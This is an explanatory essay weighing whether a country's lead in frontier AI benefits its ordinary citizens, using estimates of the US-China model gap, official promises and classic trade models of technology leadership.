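# Does a country's lead in frontier AI benefit its ordinary citizens?

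## What does it mean to lead in AI, and what would count as a benefit to citizens?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies make them. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese companies have followed some months behind. Governments and AI companies often argue that a country's people will be better off if it stays ahead.

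Whether a country's lead in AI benefits its people depends on which people we mean. An ordinary citizen here is a resident of a household near the middle of the income distribution, who lives mainly on wages and public benefits and owns few shares. People close to the AI industry mostly don't fit that description. An engineer with a large holding of Nvidia stock can gain a lot from the American lead, while a hospital porter in Ohio may get no more from it than a porter in Ontario does. The gain from leading is how much better off residents are because their country leads, compared with using the same technology from abroad somewhat later.

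### What "lead" can mean

In its narrowest sense, which is also its meaning when used without qualification, a lead is the number of months or years by which one country's best models are ahead of the best from anywhere else. But politicians and analysts also use the word for owning the industry, using AI widely, and having access that others lack, and a country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China, including one to build AI into the economy and one to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in inventing the most advanced models, but consider its position in the other races far more precarious.

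The American advantage is probably widest in ownership of the firms and chips. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than 50 percent of the world's cloud computing market. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. A country can also own a vital part of the industry without making the best models, as Taiwan does with advanced chips.

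Using AI widely is different from developing it, because a country can use models made elsewhere. CSIS notes that Airbnb runs its customer service interface on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. Whether China or the United States uses AI more depends on the survey and on whether one counts chatbots or machines. In 2024, China had about two million factory robots in operation, compared with fewer than 400,000 in the United States.

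The remaining sense of leading is having access that others are denied. A clear example came in spring 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and let only trusted defenders use it. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that a Chinese model with similarly strong abilities was openly available, and that simple techniques could get around its safeguards at least 64% of the time. They were writing for Anthropic about a competitor. Neither the American nor the Canadian public could use Mythos Preview, and the repairs to shared software protected people in both countries.

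### How large the American lead is

Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This comparison roughly measures the gap between the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, describes the usual method, which is to plot the best closed models' scores over time and find the date when a closed model first reached a given open model's score.

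Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap between open-weight models and the leading model at 93 days on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index built for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level three months earlier, and its successor stood at 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until the next strong open release. Even 64 days may overstate the gap between countries, because Moonshot had already released the model in October, before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. That would put the Chinese company between one and two months behind at the October release. But Raschka counts only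 public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI estimate from October 2026, Barry found that the best open-weight model matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's December tests, the newest evidence, suggest that the gap has "broadly held", with Kimi K3.1 Pro performing about as well as a Claude model from June.

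Other estimates range from four to nine months. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months, while its direct comparison of American and Chinese models since 2023 gives an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the Chinese lag could grow to up to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". These estimates use different tests and models, so they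 do not really contradict each other. A lead of three to eight months, depending on the task, fits nearly all of the recent estimates.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. As of September, closed models could handle tasks of eight to 12 hours that open ones could not yet manage. Either kind would do for shorter tasks, so a user would probably not notice the lag there.

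### The alternative to leading

People in a country that does not lead in AI still use it, through foreign models or slightly older domestic ones. The total benefit of AI, however large, is therefore the wrong measure of the benefit of leading. A small invented example shows how far off it is.

Suppose a typical household in each of two countries, Arden and Belmar, earns $60,000 a year. A new AI system raises incomes by 5%, or $3,000 a year, wherever people use it. Arden's companies built it, and Belmar gets an equally good one six months later. Over ten years, the household in Arden gains $30,000 and the household in Belmar gains $28,500. The gain from leading is therefore $1,500 over the decade, or $150 a year, which is 0.25% of income. Ministers in both countries could truthfully announce that AI has raised household incomes by 5%, so that figure doesn't measure the gain from leading.

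AI keeps advancing. If it adds *g* percent to incomes every year and the follower is always *L* years behind, the follower's income is lower by roughly *g* × *L* percent at any moment. The pace of progress therefore matters as much as the length of the lead. With AI adding 1% a year, a three-month lead is worth about $150 a year to the household in Arden, and an eight-month lead about $400. With AI adding 10% a year, a six-month lead would be worth $3,000.

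These sums overstate the benefit of leading because they assume that Belmar has to wait for someone else's version, when Arden's companies would normally prefer to sell it their own immediately. If they do, Belmar faces no delay, and Arden's only advantage is the money from those sales. Suppose the companies' profit on sales to Belmar equals $100 for each household in Arden, and Arden's treasury collects a fifth of it. The treasury then receives $20 per household, and the other $80 goes to shareholders. If Arden also spent $50 per household on subsidies to get its lead, a family without shares is $30 worse off, counting only these amounts.

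In another respect, these estimates understate the value of a lead. They assume that people elsewhere get the same capabilities a little later, which holds only while the foreign supplier keeps selling. Lambert reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model and are uneasy about long-term dependence on China. Downloaded weights offer some protection because nobody can recall them, but they become outdated. A follower may also be only six months behind because it has a leader to learn from. If American laboratories stopped work, Chinese progress might slow too, and everyone would wait longer. That is a reason to want some country at the frontier, but it does not by itself mean that country's residents benefit more than anyone else.

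### The ways a resident can gain or lose

One person meets AI in several roles, and the comparison with foreign AI comes out differently in each.

| Role | What AI from any country can bring | What depends on leading |
|---|---|---|
| User | Better or cheaper products | Earlier access, if companies release at home first |
| Worker | Higher output and pay, or a lost job | Jobs at AI companies and their suppliers; earlier disruption |
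| Shareholder | Profits of firms that use AI | Higher profits of the firms that make it |
| Taxpayer and recipient of public services | Revenue from a more productive economy; cheaper services | Tax on AI companies and their staff, minus subsidies |
| Person to be protected | New defences and new attacks | Time to prepare before rivals have the same tools; the risks of racing |
| Neighbour of the infrastructure | Data centres for local demand | Extra building for the world's demand, with its jobs, taxes and power use |

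The main measure of benefit to users is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for an AI assistant that costs $20 has a surplus of $30 a month. This surplus doesn't depend on the company's nationality, and a customer abroad who values the assistant equally and pays the same price gets the same surplus.

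Shareholders gain from rents, which are the profits a firm earns beyond what it needs to stay in business because rivals cannot yet match it. Of the benefits in the table, rents depend most directly on a lead, and they shrink as the lead does. When Mozilla made its comparison, the best open model was three index points behind the best closed one and cost 60% as much, which limits what the closed company can charge. Even large rents may not reach ordinary citizens, because they own few shares and foreigners can also buy shares in American companies.

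A lead can also benefit people who own nothing in the industry by improving the country's terms of trade, which are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. If foreigners pay more for American AI, each unit sold abroad buys more imported clothing or coffee. When a rival catches up and the price of AI falls, each unit buys fewer imports, and the countries that buy AI gain.

What the state can do for its citizens also depends on tax incidence and state capacity. Tax incidence describes who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends the payment. If a government charges a data centre company a new levy on electricity, the company may raise its prices or pay its staff less, so that the cost falls partly on people the levy was supposed to help. State capacity is a government's ability to collect revenue and turn it into services, payments and enforced rules. A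 country with little state capacity could have poor hospitals even if it hosted the richest AI companies in the world.

Safety and infrastructure benefits follow the market less closely. According to AISI, a lead in cyber capabilities gives early warning of when the same abilities will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply. That warning helps people only if their banks, hospitals and utilities act on it. Data centres bring construction work and local tax revenue, but they also use a lot of power. They don't have to be in the country that developed the models. An American company can build in the Gulf, and a Chinese model can run on servers in Virginia.

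### Why GDP and household income can move apart

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces within its borders in a given period. National income is what its residents earn, at home and from assets abroad, minus an allowance for machinery that wears out. National income leaves out profits that go to foreign owners. Median household income is the income of the middle household, with half of all households earning more and half earning less.

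Suppose a country has five households, which earn $30,000, $45,000, $60,000, $90,000 and $275,000, and that its national income and GDP are both $500,000. An AI company then adds $50,000 of output. Foreign shareholders receive $20,000 of that, the richest household receives $25,000 in dividends, and the second richest receives $5,000 in salary. GDP has risen by 10% and national income by 6%, but median household income is still $60,000. If the company's demand for electricity also raises everyone's power bill, the median household is worse off despite the 10% growth in GDP.

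Citizens can also benefit in ways that none of the three figures measure. A family that uses a free AI assistant instead of paying an accountant gains consumer surplus, and the accountant's lost fee may even lower GDP.

A boom in building AI also widens the gap between GDP and living standards. Spending on domestic construction and equipment counts towards GDP in the year it happens, even if the finished data centre never earns back its cost. AI chips also lose their value within a few years, which lowers national income but not GDP. CSIS calculates that American growth in the first half of 2025 was 0.1 percent, excluding information processing equipment and software. This understates growth in the rest of the economy, because American companies import much of that equipment and imports add nothing to GDP. Still, a large part of the measured growth in that half-year was investment in capacity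 that households had yet to use.

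## What do governments and companies say winning will bring?

American officials usually answer this question by listing the benefits they expect from AI. The fullest list is in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Its premise is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". According to the plan, winning would bring Americans a golden age, with new drugs, new materials and new ways to harness energy. Building data centres would create high-paying jobs, and breakthroughs in medicine and manufacturing would "increase the standard of living for all Americans".

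Only some of the promised benefits depend on leading in AI. A new drug helps an American patient just as much if a Swiss company finds it with a Chinese model, and the plan's introduction gives no reason to think otherwise. Military power and influence over standards more plausibly depend on being ahead.

The White House also concedes in the plan that slow adoption is holding AI back today, especially in large organisations and in fields such as health care, and not necessarily a shortage of models. If so, a hospital could gain more by learning to use last year's model than by getting the newest one a few months early. The administration also wants allies to build on American chips, models and applications, and it favours open-weight models. Both policies may serve American interests, but they also help people abroad get the technology sooner.

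At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had already made the promise to workers. He said the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path" and that AI would "never replace human beings", as quoted by The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. He also said American AI would be the "gold standard worldwide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025). The July plan gives less assurance about jobs. It recommends money to retrain people whose jobs AI displaces, and it directs federal agencies to study AI's effects on employment and wages.

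President Trump launched the plan at a summit called "Winning the AI Race", where he said that America started the race and "is going to win it", a line the White House put on its website. Politicians were still using this kind of language in July 2026, when the Republican congressman Brian Babin warned in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that American leadership "isn't guaranteed". That October the White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, its purpose is to ensure American leadership in the race and protect the public's interests.

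### The economists' version

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, is the closest thing to an official economic argument for leading in AI. The Great Divergence was the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The council asks whether AI will divide countries in the same way if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.

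To show how much is at stake, the council collects nine estimates of what AI will do to GDP. Daron Acemoglu, Robin Hanson, and teams led by Cristian Alonso and Iñaki Aldasoro wrote four of them. The others come from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and from Oxford Economics, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

| Estimate by | Effect of AI on GDP | Period | Region |
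|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years | United States |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | United States |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8 to 4% | 8 years | United States |
| McKinsey | 2.4 to 4.1% | Long run | World |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7 to 19.5% | Long run | United States |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | World |
| PwC | 1 to 15% | 10 years | World |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | 10 years | United States |
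| Hanson | 45% or more | Each year | World |

The council summarises the range as 1% to more than 45%, but the top figure isn't comparable with the rest because Hanson's 45% is growth per year in a world where AI can do every human task. The council describes that kind of AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, as "generally outside the scope" of its analysis. For the more limited AI it does discuss, the highest estimate is 45% after ten years.

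The council also suggests that events have "seemingly" ruled out the lowest estimates, because AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This isn't a fair test because, as the council explains in a footnote, the 1.3% comes before any gain in productivity, while the low estimates concern how much more the economy will produce after a decade of using AI.

Almost all of these studies estimate the effect of AI, not of leading in it. Four of the nine cover the whole world, so they include every country behind the leader. The American estimates don't measure how much Americans would lose by using foreign models. Alonso and colleagues come closest to estimating the effect of a lead, because their model allows countries to diverge.

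Still, the figures give a rough cost for a delay. Goldman Sachs's 7% over ten years is about 0.7% a year, so a country six months behind would be about 0.35% poorer at any moment. For a household on $60,000 whose income kept pace with GDP, that is $210 a year. The highest estimate from Aldasoro and colleagues is equivalent to about 3.8% a year, so the same delay would cost that household about $1,100 a year. As with Arden and Belmar, there is no delay if the leader's companies sell abroad immediately.

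In the council's international comparisons, the United States leads on most measures, followed by China and then the European Union. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. But the council cites a Microsoft finding that Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the frontier. A second Great Divergence would require something to turn gaps of that size into lasting differences in income. The council concludes that AI could raise the GDP of countries that "embrace" it, which a country can do without leading.

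In one comparison, countries on the American side do seem to benefit. Members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% after late 2022, while the G7 countries grew by 1.1%. However, the partnership didn't exist for most of that period, and the United States and Japan belong to both groups.

The council says very little about who within the country gains. It does not divide the extra GDP between income groups, or between wages and profits. It does discuss jobs, and finds the evidence mixed. One study it cites finds that employment is falling for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service, while others find no link between exposure and unemployment.

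Its main reason for optimism is Jevons' paradox, in which people use more of a resource after technology makes its use more efficient. Employment would grow if AI made workers more productive, the savings lowered prices, and demand then rose faster than the labour needed for each unit fell. For example, if AI halved the time it takes to draft a contract, lawyers as a group would have more work only if clients then ordered more than twice as many contracts. The argument applies equally to a country that imports its AI.

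The council accepts that AI could break the historical pattern if it learned to work as independently as people do. This looks more likely than it did in January 2026, when the council wrote that AI agents could not carry out substantial projects on their own. By September, according to Mozilla's figures, the best closed models could complete tasks that take a person eight to 12 hours. The council also predicts that pay will rise by $4,000 to $7,200 per worker, but it attributes that rise to the 2025 tax law, not AI.

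### China's AI Plus

China's government also makes promises about AI, but they are more about using it. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 focuses instead on spreading AI through the country's industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and address demographic problems. The plan doesn't mention AGI, although the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

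If AI Plus succeeds, people in China will benefit from factories, hospitals and offices that use AI well. That could happen even in a country whose best models are several months behind. But as with the American promise, the gains may not reach ordinary people, because a more productive factory may enrich its owners or the state without raising anyone's wages. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its "economic, political and social goals", and ordinary citizens may not share all of those goals.

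### How the race reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race date from China's 2017 AI plan, and companies soon cited them to oppose restrictions and seek public money. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, and both companies won large contracts. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding. One official later concluded that his claim about China was a sales pitch.

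Some of the people who spread the idea had nothing to sell. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more research funding and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Researchers who worried about catastrophic risks from AI also moved into government. Some officials under President Biden came to believe that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, and in October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

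The Trump administration continued to treat AI as a race but changed the strategy. David Sacks, then its chief AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Claims Journal (2025) reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts organised the summit at which Trump launched the Action Plan. The Associated Press's *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) described the plan as leaning heavily on ideas from Silicon Valley.

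Companies now use the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. The chipmaker Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. OpenAI invoked China in every proposal it submitted for the Action Plan, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data.

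A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this shows that the race is imaginary. Transformer has connections too, since its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that influenced the Biden policy and has close links with Anthropic. But defence contracts, lighter regulation and chip sales benefit companies directly, while a household without shares benefits only if the money or the security reaches it in some other way.

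### Changing the finish line

Some people in Washington accept the race but want to redefine winning. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, writes in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (December 4, 2026) that if America is in a race, "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans". In September he had introduced a bill to make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers and their communities. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, goes further in a statement supporting Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). She argues that the country can't leave workers behind "if we want to win", which makes sharing the gains a condition of winning and not just a result of it.

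*Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, published in December 2026, presents a similar idea. It is the final report of a task force that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Schmidt, ran with Nvidia. Its last finding is that the country should turn AI investment into "shared prosperity". The task force thinks that AI has not caused mass unemployment but that its future effects on work are unclear. The report's 19 recommendations include subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, better data on jobs, and support for workers that would start when labour-market measures crossed preset thresholds.

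Nvidia would gain from wider use of AI, though that doesn't make the proposals bad. Little of the benefit depends on leading in AI. Canada, for example, could retrain its workers and give its students subsidised accounts with an American model. A lead might bring in extra tax revenue to pay for such programmes.

### Five claims to test

The promises come down to five claims about the gain from leading.

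1. Leading raises incomes. For this to be true, the country's companies must earn a lot from customers abroad, or its residents must get better AI sooner. Enough of the gain must then reach households with few shares, through wages, prices or public spending, to exceed what those households pay for the lead in taxes and electricity bills.

2. Leading creates more jobs. The AI industry must employ more residents than it would if the country imported its models. Construction work counts only where the data centres would otherwise have gone abroad, and any jobs that residents lose earlier because AI arrives earlier count against the total.

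3. Leading makes citizens safer. Being ahead must give defenders useful time, and they must use it. The haste of the race must not create greater dangers than the lead removes.

4. Leading gives a country influence over rules and values. People abroad must adopt the leader's standards along with its products, and citizens at home must be better off as a result. The lead must also bring influence that a large market lacks. Vance's complaints in Paris about European regulation, which Bloomberg Government reported, suggest that the European Union already has some influence over AI without leading.

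5. A lead today becomes a lasting advantage. Something must make a lead of three to eight months grow, such as AI that speeds up AI research, or the leader must be able to stop rivals from copying its work. Otherwise the country has to keep paying to stay the same few months ahead.

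## When does a technology lead make the leading country richer?

The claim that a technology lead makes a country richer is much older than AI, and economists know fairly precisely when it holds. A country that learns to produce more can sell more abroad, but the extra supply lowers the price it gets, so foreigners get part of the gain. Whether the leader still ends up richer depends largely on how readily buyers switch between products and how soon other countries learn to make the same things.

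### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, Arden and Belmar, have equal numbers of workers. Arden makes only software, Belmar makes only clothing, and people in both countries want both. At first each country produces 100 units, one unit of software trades for one of clothing, and each country consumes 50 units of each. Then Arden's workers become twice as productive and make 200 units.

Software now has to get cheaper, or nobody will buy the extra 100 units. How much cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people raise their purchases of software relative to clothing when software's relative price falls by 1%. If σ is constant, doubling the relative supply of software multiplies its relative price by 2^(−1/σ).

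If σ = 0.5, people are reluctant to substitute software for clothing or the reverse, and the price of software falls to a quarter of what it was. Arden's 200 units of software are then worth only 50 units of clothing, while Belmar still has 100, so Arden earns a third of the world's income and consumes a third of each good. That gives it 67 units of software, which is more than before, and 33 of clothing, which is a third less.

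The usual measure of living standards for people with these tastes is 1/(1/software + 1/clothing). When Arden doubles its productivity, its score falls 11%, from 25 to 22.2, while Belmar's rises 78%, from 25 to 44.4.

With σ = 1, the price of software halves, which exactly offsets the doubling of output, so the countries still share world income equally and both gain 41%. With σ = 2, the price falls by only 29%, and Arden gains 71% while Belmar gains 21%. The leader gains more when its product is easier to substitute for others, because it can sell more without cutting the price as much.

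These results assume that Arden's firms compete with one another. If they instead act as a monopoly abroad and keep the export price where it was, while still competing at home, Belmar buys the same 50 units as before and gains nothing. Arden keeps 150 units and still gets its 50 units of clothing, so it gains regardless of the elasticity. But much of its income is now profit on exports, and the glut of software at home lowers the wages of the people who make it.

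| Elasticity of substitution | Arden, with competition | Belmar, with competition | Arden as a whole, with monopoly abroad | Arden's residents who live only on wages, with monopoly abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | +78% | +50% | −50% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | +73% | +15% |
| 2 | +71% | +21% | +87% | +58% |

In every row, monopoly makes Arden richer and its wage earners poorer than competition would. Wage earners gain from monopoly only if they own shares or the state taxes the profits and spends the money on them. If the firms also charged the high price at home, residents would have to pay it too.

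Arden's loss at the lowest elasticity is an example of what Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth" in 1958. *Technology and Trade* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) shows that in a model like this one, growth makes a country poorer only if the elasticity of substitution is below the share of its spending that goes on imports. Arden spends half its income on imported clothing at the start and two thirds at the end, so an elasticity of 0.5 is low enough. For a country that spends a tenth of its income on imports, the elasticity would have to be below 0.1. A large economy is therefore unlikely to lose outright, but part of its gain normally goes to foreign buyers, as it did when British cotton cloth became cheaper in the Industrial Revolution.

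### How long the follower takes to learn

Unlike Belmar, which never learned to make software, the follower in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) learns to make the leader's goods. All new goods come from the leader, which at first is the only country able to make them. After a delay, the follower learns the technique without paying for it, and production moves there because wages are lower.

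Suppose the number of goods in the world grows at a rate i, and each year the follower learns to make a fraction t of the goods that only the leader can make. The average lag is then 1/t years. In their presentation of the model, Grossman and Helpman derive the ratio of the leader's wage to the follower's in three steps.

1. In the long run the leader's goods and the follower's goods grow in number at the same rate. The follower gains t × n_N goods a year, where n_N is the number only the leader can make, and this must equal i × n_S, where n_S is the number the follower makes. So n_N/n_S = i/t.

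2. Prices are proportional to wages. If the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−θ), people buy (w_N/w_S)^(−1/(1−θ)) times as much of a typical new good as of a typical old one, where w_N and w_S are wages in the leading and following countries.

3. Everyone has a job, so the leader's labour force L_N makes all the new goods and the follower's labour force L_S makes all the old ones. Each new good therefore gets L_N/n_N workers and each old one L_S/n_S. Setting the ratio of these equal to the ratio of purchases gives

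w_N/w_S = [(i/t) × (L_S/L_N)]^(1−θ)

Workers in the leading country earn more when innovation is fast, when other countries take a long time to copy it, and when those workers are few relative to world demand for new goods.

Suppose the number of goods grows by 10% a year (i = 0.1), θ = 0.5, and the leader has one twentieth as many workers as the follower, roughly the size of the United States relative to the rest of the world. With a lag of five years, t is 0.2 and the wage ratio is the square root of 0.5 × 20, or about 3.2. With a lag of three months, t is 4 and the formula gives a ratio of about 0.7. But the leader's workers can also make old goods, so they would not accept lower wages than the follower's workers. Some of them make old goods, wages become equal, and the leader has no premium.

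With these numbers, the premium disappears at any lag below six months and is about 15% at a lag of eight months. Estimates of the American lead in AI range from three to eight months, so they fall on both sides of the six-month threshold. However, the model applies the lag to every new product in the economy, and a short lead in AI doesn't change how long other countries take to copy other products, such as jet engines.

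A higher relative wage also doesn't guarantee a higher standard of living, because the leader's residents can buy goods more cheaply when production moves to a country with lower wages. Grossman and Helpman cite Helpman's 1993 result that the leader must gain from faster transfer if diffusion is slow to begin with. In the example above, the leader's workers can buy the most when the lag is about 16 years, so they would benefit from being copied sooner if the lag were 50 years. With a lag of months, though, faster copying can only lower their living standards or leave them unchanged.

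### Can a rival's progress make the leader poorer?

Krugman's model compares long-run outcomes at different lags. Paul Samuelson considered a more immediate case, in which China gets better at producing something America exports. Samuelson (2004), *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization*, concludes that this can make Americans permanently poorer, even with free trade and full employment.

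His example has 100 American workers and 1,000 Chinese workers, and everyone splits their spending equally between two goods. An American can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Without trade, income per head is 0.5 in the United States and 0.05 in China. With trade, each country makes the good it is relatively better at producing, and both incomes double, to 1.0 and 0.1.

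Samuelson then considers two ways China's productivity could improve. If it quadruples in good 2, which China already exports, the price of that good falls and both countries' incomes double again. But if it rises from 0.05 to 0.8 in good 1, both countries are then four times as productive in good 1 as in good 2, so neither has any reason to trade. American income falls back to 0.5, while China's income per head doubles.

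This is an extreme case, as Samuelson admits. In a milder version with three goods, both countries make the third good until China doubles its productivity at making it and takes over the whole industry. World output rises by about 19%, but America's share drops from a half to a third, so its income falls by 20.6%.

Ralph Gomory and William Baumol had already concluded, more generally, that a country can gain from a larger share of world income even when world output falls. Gomory's *Inherent Conflict in International Trade* describes how they considered every combination of productivities that two countries could have, up to a maximum in each industry. World output is highest when both countries are good at many things. Suppose the world produces 100 when two similar countries divide the industries evenly, and 85 when one has most of the industries and 70% of the income. The dominant country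 gets 59.5 instead of 50, while the other gets 25.5.

On this view, a country's ideal trading partner makes a few things extremely well and leaves the country to make the rest. Gomory's example is a high-technology country that buys a few goods from an agricultural one. When the partner is very poor, its progress usually helps both countries, but beyond a certain point further progress hurts the leader. *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox* (Lai, 2008) finds a similar turning point in a different model, where the leader at first gains from unpaid copying of its technology and later loses from it.

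None of this means that the leader should block trade. Samuelson warned that a democracy that does so to defend itself may end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". Getting ahead also affects other countries differently from keeping them behind. In another model that Grossman and Helpman discuss, a leader that moves further ahead through its own progress raises incomes in both countries. A follower that catches up always gains, but it may hurt the leader.

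### The replies and the evidence

One reply is that the leader may lose only while the rival is partway through catching up. In Samuelson's three-good example, once China has taken over good 3, Americans import all of it, so further Chinese progress makes that good cheaper for them. If China's productivity in good 3 doubled a second time, American income would return to its original level, and further progress would leave Americans better off than before China improved at all. Lai describes a related result, proved by Ronald Jones and Roy Ruffin, that a leader can gain by giving away its best technology if the countries' sizes fall within a certain range.

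Another reply is that the world has more than two countries. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes a simulation of 75 countries that Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang published in 2014. They compared Chinese growth that raises productivity equally in every industry with growth that brings every industry to the same fraction of the world's best productivity. On Samuelson's reasoning, the second pattern should be worse for Americans because it makes China more like the United States. But in the simulation, most countries, including the United States, gained more from the second pattern. Many countries were already good at the things China was good at, so this pattern made China less like its average trading partner. Because the simulation compares two kinds of Chinese growth, it can't show how Americans would have fared had China not grown.

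Bitzer, Görg and Schröder (2012), in *Can Trade Really Hurt?*, looked for Samuelson's effect in industry data from 17 rich countries between 1973 and 2000. They reasoned that foreign buyers can learn from exported products by taking them apart. To estimate how much knowledge each industry sent abroad, they multiplied its accumulated research spending by the share of its output that it exported. They then tested whether industries that sent more knowledge abroad produced less at home with the same workers, capital and materials.

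In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Bitzer and colleagues estimated that doubling the research contained in an industry's exports went with only about 1% lower output in that industry. They found no such effect for exports to other large rich economies, Latin America or eastern Europe. They did find one for exports to developing Asia, but it came from China, and that estimate is small and only weakly significant. The effect was no larger for the United States than for other countries.

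The study supports part of Samuelson's argument, but it doesn't measure whether anyone became poorer. In its model, harm to the leading country comes with falling output in the affected industry, so output is a reasonable thing to check. But lower output doesn't prove harm, because an industry can shrink while the country gains from cheaper imports, as the Jones and Ruffin result shows.

*Competitiveness* (Krugman, 1994), an essay against treating countries like rival companies, provides more direct evidence on national income. Krugman argued that if foreign competition were making Americans poorer through trade, their purchasing power would grow more slowly than their output, because their exports would buy fewer imports. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%. Growth in living standards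 had slowed sharply, but 91% of the slowdown came from weaker productivity growth at home.

The gap of 0.08 percentage points a year adds up to about 1.4% over 17 years. This is a modest loss for a period in which Japan and western Europe were catching up, though the figures end before China became a major exporter.

Krugman also explains why comparing countries to companies fails. Coca-Cola's workers buy hardly any Pepsi, so one company's success usually comes at the other's expense. Countries buy one another's products, and they make most of what they consume. When he wrote, American exports were only about 10% of the value the economy produced, while a company like General Motors sells almost everything to people who don't work there. He accepts that countries compete for status and power, but losing status is different from losing income. Politicians who talk about an AI race often treat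 the two as the same.

### When the followers pay

In Krugman's 1979 model, the follower country gets each technique for free. Eaton and Kortum (2006), in *Innovation, Diffusion, and Trade*, instead assume that inventors collect the full value of their ideas at home and abroad. Faster diffusion can then raise wages in the leading country relative to wages in the follower country.

In their main numerical example, the leader is five times as productive at research and the follower has ten times as many workers. If ideas never spread, 6.25% of workers in each country do research, and wages are 1.20 times as high in the leading country. If half a percent of ideas spread each year, the leader earns royalties from the follower's large market, which makes research much more attractive in the leading country. The share of the leader's workers who do research rises to about 25%, while the follower's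 share falls to about 2%, and the wage ratio rises to 1.37.

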